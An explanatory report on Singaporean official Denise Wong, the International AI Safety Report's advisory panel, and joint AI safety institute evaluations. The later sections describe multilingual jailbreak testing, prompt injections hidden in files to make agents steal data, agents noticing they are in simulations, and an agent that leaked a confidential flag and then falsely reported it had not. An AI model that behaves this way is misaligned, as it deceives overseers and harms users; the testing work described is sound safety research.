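# Denise Wong and Singapore's part in the International AI Safety Report

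## Denise Wong's posts and Singapore at the AI summits

Denise Wong is a senior official at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore agency that develops and regulates the digital and media sectors. She is also Singapore's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, so her name appears in the interim edition of May 2024 and the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026. The report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and includes large language models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and governments and international bodies nominate the panel's members to advise him.

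### Wong's posts

Before working on AI, Wong was a Justices' Law Clerk and an assistant registrar at the Supreme Court of Singapore, and then State Counsel in the civil division of the Attorney-General's Chambers, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Denise Wong*. She joined IMDA on 1 September 2021 as director of its Strategic Policy and Operations Cluster, where the work was mostly about online content. She led the team that took amendments on social media harms through Parliament, set up an office to regulate the platforms, and oversaw the teams that dealt with misinformation and telecom scams.

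She later took up her current main post, as assistant chief executive of IMDA in charge of its Data Innovation and Protection Group. The group covers AI and data innovation, "ecosystem development", and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator, according to IMDA's *Data Innovation & Protection*. A conference profile, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Denise Wong*, describes her job as developing governance policy for AI and data and promoting their adoption by industry. Singapore's ministers have paired governance and adoption in much the same way abroad.

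Wong became commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) on 1 April 2026, so older profiles that call her deputy commissioner are out of date. She had been deputy since 1 July 2023, and she kept her IMDA post, as PDPC announced in *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026). As deputy she oversaw enforcement of the Personal Data Protection Act and worked on sandboxes, in which companies could try out privacy-enhancing technologies while still protecting the data. As commissioner she oversees all regulatory and enforcement decisions, advises the government on data protection and leads the commission when it represents Singapore abroad on data protection. She held both the PDPC and IMDA posts through the summer. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) listed her under both titles at its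 Singapore forum in July 2026, and an interview with her as commissioner came out on 26 August.

In that interview, DPEX Network's *PDPC Commissioner Denise Wong on Governing Agentic AI* (2026), Wong gave three aims for her tenure: working out how the Act applies to new technology, protecting children's privacy, and building a community of data protection officers, companies and regulators. Much of the rest was about AI agents, which act and make decisions for the user, whereas chatbots mainly answer questions. In January 2026 IMDA had issued a governance framework for agents, under which organisations should assess and limit the risks beforehand, keep humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable end users to act responsibly. Wong said legal experts were considering whether existing private law can settle who is liable when an agent is involved, and she treated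 the question as open.

Wong is also co-director of the Singapore AI Safety Institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its safety. Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as the institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA, the government agency responsible for the institute, develops baseline policy, handles relations with institutes abroad and works with the centre on the technical side, according to the institute's *About Us*. Wong oversees the policy, engineering and research programmes. She cannot have become co-director before the designation, and the interim edition naming her was already out by that day, so she must have joined the panel first, as an IMDA official.

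Her remaining post is co-chair of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that promotes responsible AI. It has 46 member countries plus the European Union, and Singapore was one of the fifteen founding members in 2020. Since July 2024 it has formed a single partnership with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes a Council of ministers that sets the overall direction, a Plenary that meets twice a year and does the main work, and a Steering Group that prepares proposals in between. South Korea and Singapore share the chair in 2026, Digital Today reported. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026) lists two ministers, Singapore's Josephine Teo and Korea's Bae Kyunghoon, as the co-chairs when the Council met on 20 February 2026. Wong probably co-chairs at the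 level below, in the Plenary or the Steering Group.

The evidence for the institute and GPAI posts is also older than the evidence for the other two. Both appear in the Asia Tech x Singapore profile, which advertised an event in May 2026 but still listed Wong as deputy commissioner, so it was presumably written before April. The profile gives no start dates, so it is good evidence that she held the posts in early 2026 but only suggests that she held them in December. But the April announcement left her in charge of AI governance policy at IMDA, so it would be odd if she had given up the institute post.

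### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The report began at the first AI summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Later intergovernmental summits in the series took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models and some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. They acknowledged that nobody fully understood what such models could do, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

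The next day they agreed on a way to do it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that the UK had commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair a review of the research and would provide the secretariat. Countries that had attended, together with other partner countries, would send representatives to an advisory panel. Singapore had attended, which is how it got the seat Wong now holds. The review would summarise existing research and identify priorities for more, but it would make no recommendations on policy or regulation. Its subject has since widened from frontier AI to general-purpose AI, which includes everyday chatbots as well as the most capable models.

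Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, took part by video, and Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, went in person. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that Lee would speak about the country's "practical, risk-based approach". The declaration has a list of "countries represented" rather than signatures, and the list includes Singapore, 27 other countries and the European Union.

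Singapore's contribution was in AI testing. Lee pointed to AI Verify, Singapore's existing toolkit for testing AI systems, and welcomed the UK's new AI safety institute and its cooperation with Singapore on safety tests, according to the Economic Development Board's *Better global understanding, cooperation needed for safe, ethical AI development* (2023). Teo said that IMDA had partnered with the British institute to build tools for evaluating frontier models, as GovInsider's *The UK’s AI Safety Summit* reported. IMDA was therefore working with the British institute half a year before Singapore had a safety institute of its own.

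It is unclear whether Wong attended the Bletchley summit. The foreign ministry's notice names only Lee and Teo, and its notice for Seoul six months later also names only politicians. Such notices name the people who lead a delegation, so Wong could have attended either summit without being mentioned.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. Lee's successor, Lawrence Wong, joined the leaders' session by video. Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, represented Singapore in person, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024).

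Singapore joined all three of the summit's texts, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on the first day, and ministers agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement on the second. Ten countries and the European Union joined the leaders' texts, and Singapore was the only one from Southeast Asia. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union backed the Ministerial Statement, including Indonesia and the Philippines. China, which was on the Bletchley list, did not join any of the Seoul texts.

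The Statement of Intent matters most for the report. In it, the leaders said they meant to draw on shared scientific assessments, such as the report, when setting and aligning their policies, "where appropriate". That is a weak promise, and "where appropriate" weakens it further, but it gives a document without recommendations a way to influence policy. The leaders also said they aimed to form an international network for AI safety science. The ministers noted the interim edition and looked forward to the final one. They also recognised a need for testing methods that take account of the world's cultures and languages, which Singapore later specialised in. Singapore designated its safety institute on the day the ministers agreed to this.

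### Paris, February 2025

The AI Action Summit in Paris followed in February 2025, a few weeks after the first full edition of the report. Teo, by now Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced three initiatives there, which the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives* (2025) describes:

- the Global AI Assurance Pilot;
- a joint testing report with Japan on the safety of large language models in ten languages;
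- an evaluation report on the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, in which people from across the Asia-Pacific region tried to provoke models into harmful or biased answers.

The red teaming exercise revealed marked socio-economic biases, which were particularly prominent in languages other than English. A developer that checked its model only in English would have underestimated them. The joint test with Japan was an early product of the network the leaders had wanted in Seoul.

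IMDA ran the assurance pilot with the AI Verify Foundation. It brought together companies that sell AI testing and companies that were already using generative AI in real products, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, so the tests covered finished applications. A model that does well on general safety tests may still misbehave once a firm has connected it to its own documents and customers, and a test of the model alone will not catch that. At the launch, the ministry hoped the pilot would yield good practice for testing applications, shape future standards, and help a market for independent testers grow in Singapore and elsewhere.

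Teo announced the work in Paris, but much of it came from organisations where Wong holds a senior post. IMDA was one of the pilot's two founders, and Wong's group there oversees AI governance policy. The pilot is therefore close to her area of responsibility, though this does not show that she devised it.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Teo discussed the second full edition of the report on a panel with Bengio at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The moderator, Lee Tiedrich, a senior adviser to the report, asked what it looks like to turn the science into tools that people around the world can use. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) began by explaining why a small state should care about AI safety. Singapore does not own Boeing or Airbus, she said, but it could not run an air hub without concerning itself with how others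 build and maintain aircraft and how controllers manage the traffic. Similarly, a region that wants to adopt AI widely has to know how to limit the risks, even if the technology comes from elsewhere.

She then argued that policymakers have to turn their understanding of safety into guardrails that work in practice, which will often mean standards, regulations and laws. She worried that badly aimed rules would slow innovation and also give citizens a false promise of protection. Her example of a well-aimed rule was a law Singapore had passed the year before in response to abusive AI-generated images. Online services had argued that they do not generate such material. The law accepts this but requires them to remove the material once someone has notified them. It therefore regulates the distribution of harmful content rather than the models themselves.

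Teo compared ordinary AI users to a family buying a couch from IKEA. The family relies on the shop to have tested the couch, perhaps with 25,000 jumps, and nobody expects them to run the test themselves. AI users have no such assurance yet, and Teo thought it unreasonable to make them set safety conditions that they have no power to enforce. She did not claim to know which requirements should be mandatory and which industry could decide for itself, but she mentioned insurance schemes as one incentive under discussion. She favoured releasing testing frameworks and toolkits now, admitting their shortcomings, and continuing to fund research to improve them. A second scientific meeting in Singapore would update the research priorities that the first had set out in the Singapore Consensus of 2025, and she expected systems of several interacting AI agents to feature prominently.

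Teo's priorities were narrower than those of the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm. She said that within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) she would start with the dangers governments already face, above all harmful images and AI in cyberattacks, because a conversation that felt too theoretical would lose her colleagues' attention before any cooperation began. Her argument for this order is reasonable, but it leaves open when ASEAN would address the less visible risks.

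Tiedrich also asked whether governments or certified outside auditors, like those in accounting, should do the evaluating. In reply, Teo said what to test first but did not choose between the two. The assurance pilot used commercial testers, which suggests that Singapore sees a large role for outside firms.

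## What the Expert Advisory Panel does and Wong's seat on it

Wong's seat lets her comment on drafts of the report, but not approve or block them. The panel's rules are in the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, published on 1 February 2024, when the report still had that longer name. The UK announced the first members the same day and said it had taken inspiration from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to the UK Government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and no government has that power over the AI report.

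### The rules of February 2024

Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated one of the panel's 32 members. The rules don't require members to have scientific expertise, so a government can nominate a professor or, as Singapore did, a regulator. Membership is reviewed after each AI summit.

Bengio, as chair, then appoints the report's writers and a group of senior advisers. The panel advises him, but he makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version.

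The panel meets at least twice while each report is being developed. Bengio chairs the meetings, and members give feedback on drafts. In his foreword to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) recalled that members commented first on the scope of the interim edition and later on the full draft. A secretariat convenes the meetings, collates the comments and coordinates the edits. The UK's AI safety institute hosted the secretariat, so British officials handled the comments of every other government.

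Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides. The secretariat then circulates a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

After publication, members are also supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries so that policymakers and technologists there use them, according to *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), an announcement from ELLIS Alicante, the research institute that Spain's member directs.

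These procedures formally cover only the interim edition and the first full one. The UK was supposed to review them before any further report, but its page for them, the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), records only one later change, a July 2025 update to the list of members. For the second full edition, the best source is the account of the process that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) included in it. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society, and the writers took up their feedback "where appropriate". The panel gave "technical feedback only".

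### Ireland's objections

One member's disagreement is fully public. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder, was Ireland's nominee. He was still unhappy with the near-final version of the interim edition and used his right to have his views noted. They fill a page headed "Differing views", just before the glossary.

His first objection was that the tone was excessively negative. He granted that the draft described the future of AI as open, but he thought the language could leave the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. Policymakers, he thought, might then take less notice of the report.

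He also wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to describe regulatory approaches as well as technical remedies. He wanted them to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys a system, and called the lack of this a "significant omission".

Bengio did not change the interim edition enough to satisfy Seoighe, and published it with the objections attached. The next edition went further towards meeting them. Seoighe said in January 2025 that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts over human rights and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with it in later versions, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025). The complaint about tone may also have had an effect. The opening pages of *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) include a new sentence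 saying that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, in most applications. It reads like an answer to Seoighe, though Bengio does not attribute it to him. The request about regulation was harder to grant, because the rules forbid policy recommendations and a survey of regulatory approaches can easily end up ranking them.

The contents pages of the two full editions list no "Differing views" section, but this is only weak evidence that everyone agreed by then. Members can choose whether to have a disagreement noted, and an official might not want to publish one under their country's name. For the same reasons, the absence of noted views from Wong and the 30 other members in the interim edition doesn't show that they all agreed with the text. Some may have agreed, and others may have raised objections privately and dropped them.

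### The three editions

| Edition | Date | Contributors | Who nominated the panel | Scope | Wong's listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | General-purpose AI | By name, with her group at IMDA |
| First full | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | General-purpose AI, with added topics such as open-weight models | By name, with her group at IMDA |
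| Second full | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | "Emerging risks" from general-purpose AI | By name in the published author list |

PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) gives the exact date of the second full edition. That edition's contributor pages list only the countries and organisations that nominated panel members, including Singapore, and refer readers to a website for the members' names. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes Wong in its author list. The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 gives her full IMDA title in its list of members.

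Wong is one of 24 members, out of the original 32, who appear in all three editions. Several countries changed their nominee. Ireland, for example, replaced Seoighe with Aoife McLysaght.

Bengio let more outsiders comment as the report grew. He kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but then asked them for evidence because they do much of the relevant research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the first full edition, and OpenAI joined them for the second.

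#### The narrower scope of 2026

The interim edition and the first full edition covered a wide range of harms. After the interim edition, Bengio said he wanted to discuss the environment and the global "AI divide" in more detail, and the first full edition gave each its own section. Bengio and colleagues limited the second full edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs, but dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy, copyright, and the sections on the AI divide and market concentration.

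After what he called extensive consultation, Bengio gave two reasons for narrowing the report. Rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, as it is at the frontier, and a narrower report would complement other assessments, including one from a new United Nations scientific panel. Both reasons are sensible, but the change was a loss for members who cared about the wider questions. Ireland had fought to include human rights, and a year later the second edition left the subject largely to those other assessments.

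Singapore also had a stake in this, because privacy is part of Wong's work and bias was a main finding of the country's red teaming exercise. Her view of the narrowing, if she had one, is unknown.

#### The absence of the United States

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Saif Khan, a US Commerce Department official, sat on the panel for the first two editions, and in July 2025 the UK still listed Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department, as an American member. The 2026 edition names no American nominee. When it came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment.

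The report's description of its backing has changed. In 2026 the panel had nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". The total was 32, made up of 29 countries and three international organisations, so the new wording does not by itself show that more countries took part.

Nobody has established why the United States left. It may have disliked the content or been pulling back from international bodies generally. The second explanation fits what it did elsewhere, though both could be true. In January 2026 it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and in February it voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio regretted the loss of consensus but did not need American consent to publish.

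### What is known of Wong's contribution

Wong's membership of the panel is well documented. It gave her the chance to comment on the scope and text of the interim edition and on drafts of the two that followed. There is no public record of which meetings she attended, what she asked for or whether the writers accepted it. The secretariat does not publish individual members' comments, and Wong does not seem to have given a public account of her work on the panel.

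The report's findings do not show what Wong contributed. The first two editions carry a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any government that supported it. The 2026 disclaimer is slightly looser, since the report "does not necessarily" represent those views, but it still gives no basis for attributing a finding to a member. For example, the interim edition has a section on privacy-enhancing technologies, which explains that many of them do not yet scale to large models. Wong has worked on sandboxes for these technologies, but that does not show that she influenced the section, because privacy is a standard topic in AI research and the writers could easily have included it without her.

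Seoighe, describing the same role, called himself a conduit who connected Ireland's AI experts to the report, and he named three academics, Barry O'Sullivan, Susan Leavy and Alan Smeaton. He also said that Leavy, an AI ethicist, had become part of the core writing group, although the report lists her among the senior advisers. On his account, a member's influence may come partly from finding the right experts at home and passing on their views.

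Wong was well placed to do something similar, and may have sent drafts to researchers at Singapore's AI safety institute and returned their comments. This is only a guess from her position, and a regulator may use the role differently from a research funder like Ireland's member.

It is also unclear how far Wong has carried out the duty to promote the findings. Singapore's most visible promotion of them was Josephine Teo's panel with Bengio in New Delhi.

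### Whether government nominees could bend the science

One objection to this arrangement is that a scientific report ought to follow the evidence, and governments have interests in what it concludes. In July 2025 about half of the panel's members worked for governments or state agencies. Members are "representatives" under the rules, and some of the countries that send them also use the term. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* page, for example, describes the researcher Liming Zhu as "Australia's representative". Wong's job combines governing AI with promoting its adoption. Under this arrangement, an official in that position could press for milder wording because their agency's goals had led them to believe sincerely that a draft overstated a risk. There is no sign that Wong did so.

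The main protection is that panel members do not control the text. Bengio has the final say, and in all three editions the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Two disputes suggest that this works. Bengio published the interim edition even though Ireland thought it too gloomy, and he published the 2026 edition even though the United States withheld its support.

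There is also a case for having officials on the panel. Governments are the intended readers, and they are more likely to use a report that their own people have examined. Officials can warn the writers when a passage will confuse ministers.

Quiet influence is harder to rule out. Bengio has to seek consensus before he decides, which gives him a reason to accommodate members when the harm seems small. A sentence could become vaguer between two drafts without anyone outside knowing that a government had asked for it. Members can note a dissent, but that only reveals objections that failed. If the secretariat published the comments with the writers' replies, outsiders could check for such changes. Without that, the public record shows that no government has a veto, but not how much the comments changed.

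### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is designed differently. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years "in their personal capacity". Candidates apply through an open call with published criteria. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and continue to do so if appointed. The Secretary-General recommends a list, giving "due consideration" to nominations from governments, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

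Members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel serve in a personal capacity, but governments still disagreed over their appointment. The United States forced a recorded vote in February 2026, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained and objected to the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions, including a management post at a state-owned bank. The UK urged the new members to agree on how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. Rules on dissent for the International AI Safety Report had been published two years earlier, before its first edition.

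Members of the UN panel have outside interests too, and some work at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The two bodies also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and Balaraman Ravindran of India sits on both panels. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than if different people had written them.

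Singapore's government supports the UN effort. Josephine Teo welcomed the panel in *Closing remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* and argued that AI governance is complex enough to need the panel's mix of disciplines. The panel's member from Singapore is Leslie Teo, who leads work on a large language model for Southeast Asia at AI Singapore, a national research programme.

Leslie Teo sits on the UN panel, whose members wrote its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July. The members affirm broad agreement with its findings, though none has to endorse every point, so Teo presumably accepts most of them. Wong has made no such affirmation about the AI safety report, which other people wrote.

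## Singapore in the network of AI safety institutes

Singapore does some of the research in the network of AI safety institutes, whereas members of the advisory panel comment on other people's research. Staff at the institute that Wong co-directs have designed and run tests of AI models and written up the results with colleagues from other countries.

### How the network began

The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. In its mission statement, the network traced its origin to the Seoul Statement of Intent (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. According to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the US was the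 first chair, and the early priorities included testing foundation models and managing the risks of synthetic content. MDDI said Singapore co-led the work on testing. In the same month, Singapore and the UK also signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI safety, which gave their institutes a bilateral agreement.

The network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the name changed because members wanted to concentrate on the science of measuring AI and keep up with the technology. The UK became the network's coordinator. The trade press noticed that the new name left out "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

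Britain and America had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes earlier that year, with the American one becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No government cited these changes as a reason for renaming the network, but the new name was probably easier for the US government to accept. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and two months later promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (CAISI, 2026). The network still had the same ten members in July 2026.

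### The Singapore AI Safety Institute

IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funding body, pay for the Digital Trust Centre, and Nanyang Technological University hosts it, according to IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*. The funding is about S$10 million a year. The centre opened in 2022 to research "trust technologies", two years before the government designated it the safety institute.

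IMDA contributes to the institute's technical work as well as its policy and foreign relations. Singapore used Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit developed by a division of IMDA, for its joint tests. Outside the network, the Singapore AI Safety Institute studies emotional dependency on AI and "cognitive offloading", in which people hand their thinking over to a machine.

Wong oversees the institute, and the full reports on the joint tests described below do not list her as a contributor.

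### The pilot of 2024

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes checked whether they would get the same result from the same model. In October and November 2024, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers.

Singapore first measured the model's accuracy on school maths problems at 89.9%, while the UK measured 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's reply in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's figure for the same model rose to 96.2%.

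They also tested reading comprehension, including questions whose answers were not in the text. The US scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The gap came from differences in the instructions this time, not from a mistake. The Americans had written more detailed instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the others kept theirs basic. Which approach is better depends on whether the tester wants to know the best a model can do or what it does with little help.

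The US alone ran a benchmark in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The network's members acknowledged that models probably already scored close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, especially the maths and reading ones. They accepted this because they wanted to learn about procedure, so the scores are not evidence about Llama's safety.

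### The test in ten languages

Singapore and Japan then led a test of whether a model's safeguards still work when the user writes in a language other than English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first results on 10 February 2025, during the Paris summit, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

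The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Members produced over 6,000 new translations, although some languages got only part of the set.

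#### One request, from translation to score

In one type of prompt from the privacy category, a user asks for help finding private information about a named person. The English original comes from a public benchmark. For the Farsi version, the Canadian institute machine-translated the prompt and had a native speaker check the result. Singapore's staff then gave both models the Farsi prompt and saved the replies.

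A separate AI model, the judge, scores each reply on whether it is acceptable and whether it is a refusal. A Farsi speaker in Canada scores it on the same two questions, using a guide that Singapore wrote. A model can pass without refusing, because a relevant reply that doesn't enable harm is also acceptable. If the two scores differ, the person's score counts towards the published safety rate, and the case is counted in a separate "discrepancy rate".

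The judge and the person disagreed most often when the model opened with a warning about consent and the law, then explained how to get the information anyway. The judge often accepted such a reply because of the warning, while the person rejected it because of the advice.

Other disagreements came from language and culture. Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal impolite, and the models' Farsi replies often explained first and declined later. The judge missed these later refusals. It also made plain errors. In one French test, a model told to protect a password said it could not reveal it, but then named the password while denying that this was the word, and the judge recorded the secret as safe.

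The human scores are not a perfect standard either. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Canada's Cantonese annotator accepted a reply with usable details on faking a video of a public figure because the guide allowed such replies if they carried a warning, but the annotator called that rule questionable. Elsewhere, an annotator rejected a reply despite its warnings. Similar replies could therefore be accepted in one language and rejected in another.

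#### Results

Human evaluators rated an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Every language scored within roughly 10 to 15% of English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time. On privacy, though, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

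The judge disagreed with the human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In Japanese, it was larger than the gap between languages that the test was meant to measure. An institute that relied on the judge alone could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about how well Japanese users are protected.

Some of the safety scores also reflect something other than safety. One model answered half of its Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score mostly reflects replies in other languages. In French, a model passed a jailbreaking test only because it failed to decode the hidden question. Vij and colleagues also note that they used a single run per language and had few annotators for most languages, and that translated prompts are a poor substitute for prompts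 originally written in each language.

The exercise had a smaller cybersecurity part. The UK tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks and on over 130,000 prompts from a French dataset, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations to see whether language affected the model's hacking ability. The teams agreed on their prompting methods beforehand, so they avoided much of the checking the pilot had needed.

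### The test of AI agents

The network published a third joint test when it met in Vancouver on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The test covered AI agents, and every member except the US took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led that on cybersecurity.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe both in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore ran two unnamed models through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A further group was vague enough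 that a careless agent might send private information to the wrong person. Human annotators and two judge models scored the agent's whole record, including its reasoning and tool use.

The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, so they are less alarming than they look beside those of the ten-language test. An agent could fail by refusing an innocent request or using a tool wrongly, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution. Seah and colleagues also warn against comparing the two tests directly, because they used different models and topics.

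Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. On innocent tasks with hidden instructions, both models appeared safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the models were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Judging agents was harder than judging chat. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one.

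For the cybersecurity work, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two other models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings to see which ones mattered. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could use, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, added almost no successes.

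The testers also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A stronger model might have worked around such faults, but the faults may have made these two look less capable than they were, which is a risky error when testing how well a model can hack.

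### Singapore's test with South Korea

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network had published no further joint test by November 2026. Singapore continued joint testing with Korea. In June 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reported that the two countries' institutes had tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, when nobody is attacking them.

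Each institute designed six tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund. Each then built its own test environment and ran all twelve tasks on the same three unnamed models, ten times per task. A fourth model played the user and scored the runs against a list of yes-or-no criteria. People checked a tenth of the records. The table gives the share of completed runs in which an agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

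| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most of the pairs are close, and with about 60 runs behind each figure, gaps of a few points could be due to chance. The exception is model B, which completed far fewer of Singapore's tasks correctly in Korea's environment, though it was almost perfectly safe in both environments. Baek and colleagues take the differences as a sign that results are hard to reproduce with separately built software, even when both sides agree on the tasks and scoring.

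Agents often completed their tasks but leaked confidential data in the process. In one of Singapore's tasks, a pushy customer demanded confidential details about a company's supplier. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every criterion for correctness, but neither had a fully safe run. In a refund task, one agent noted that it must not tell the customer about an internal risk flag, but did so, and then reported that it had not.

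### What the tests are good for

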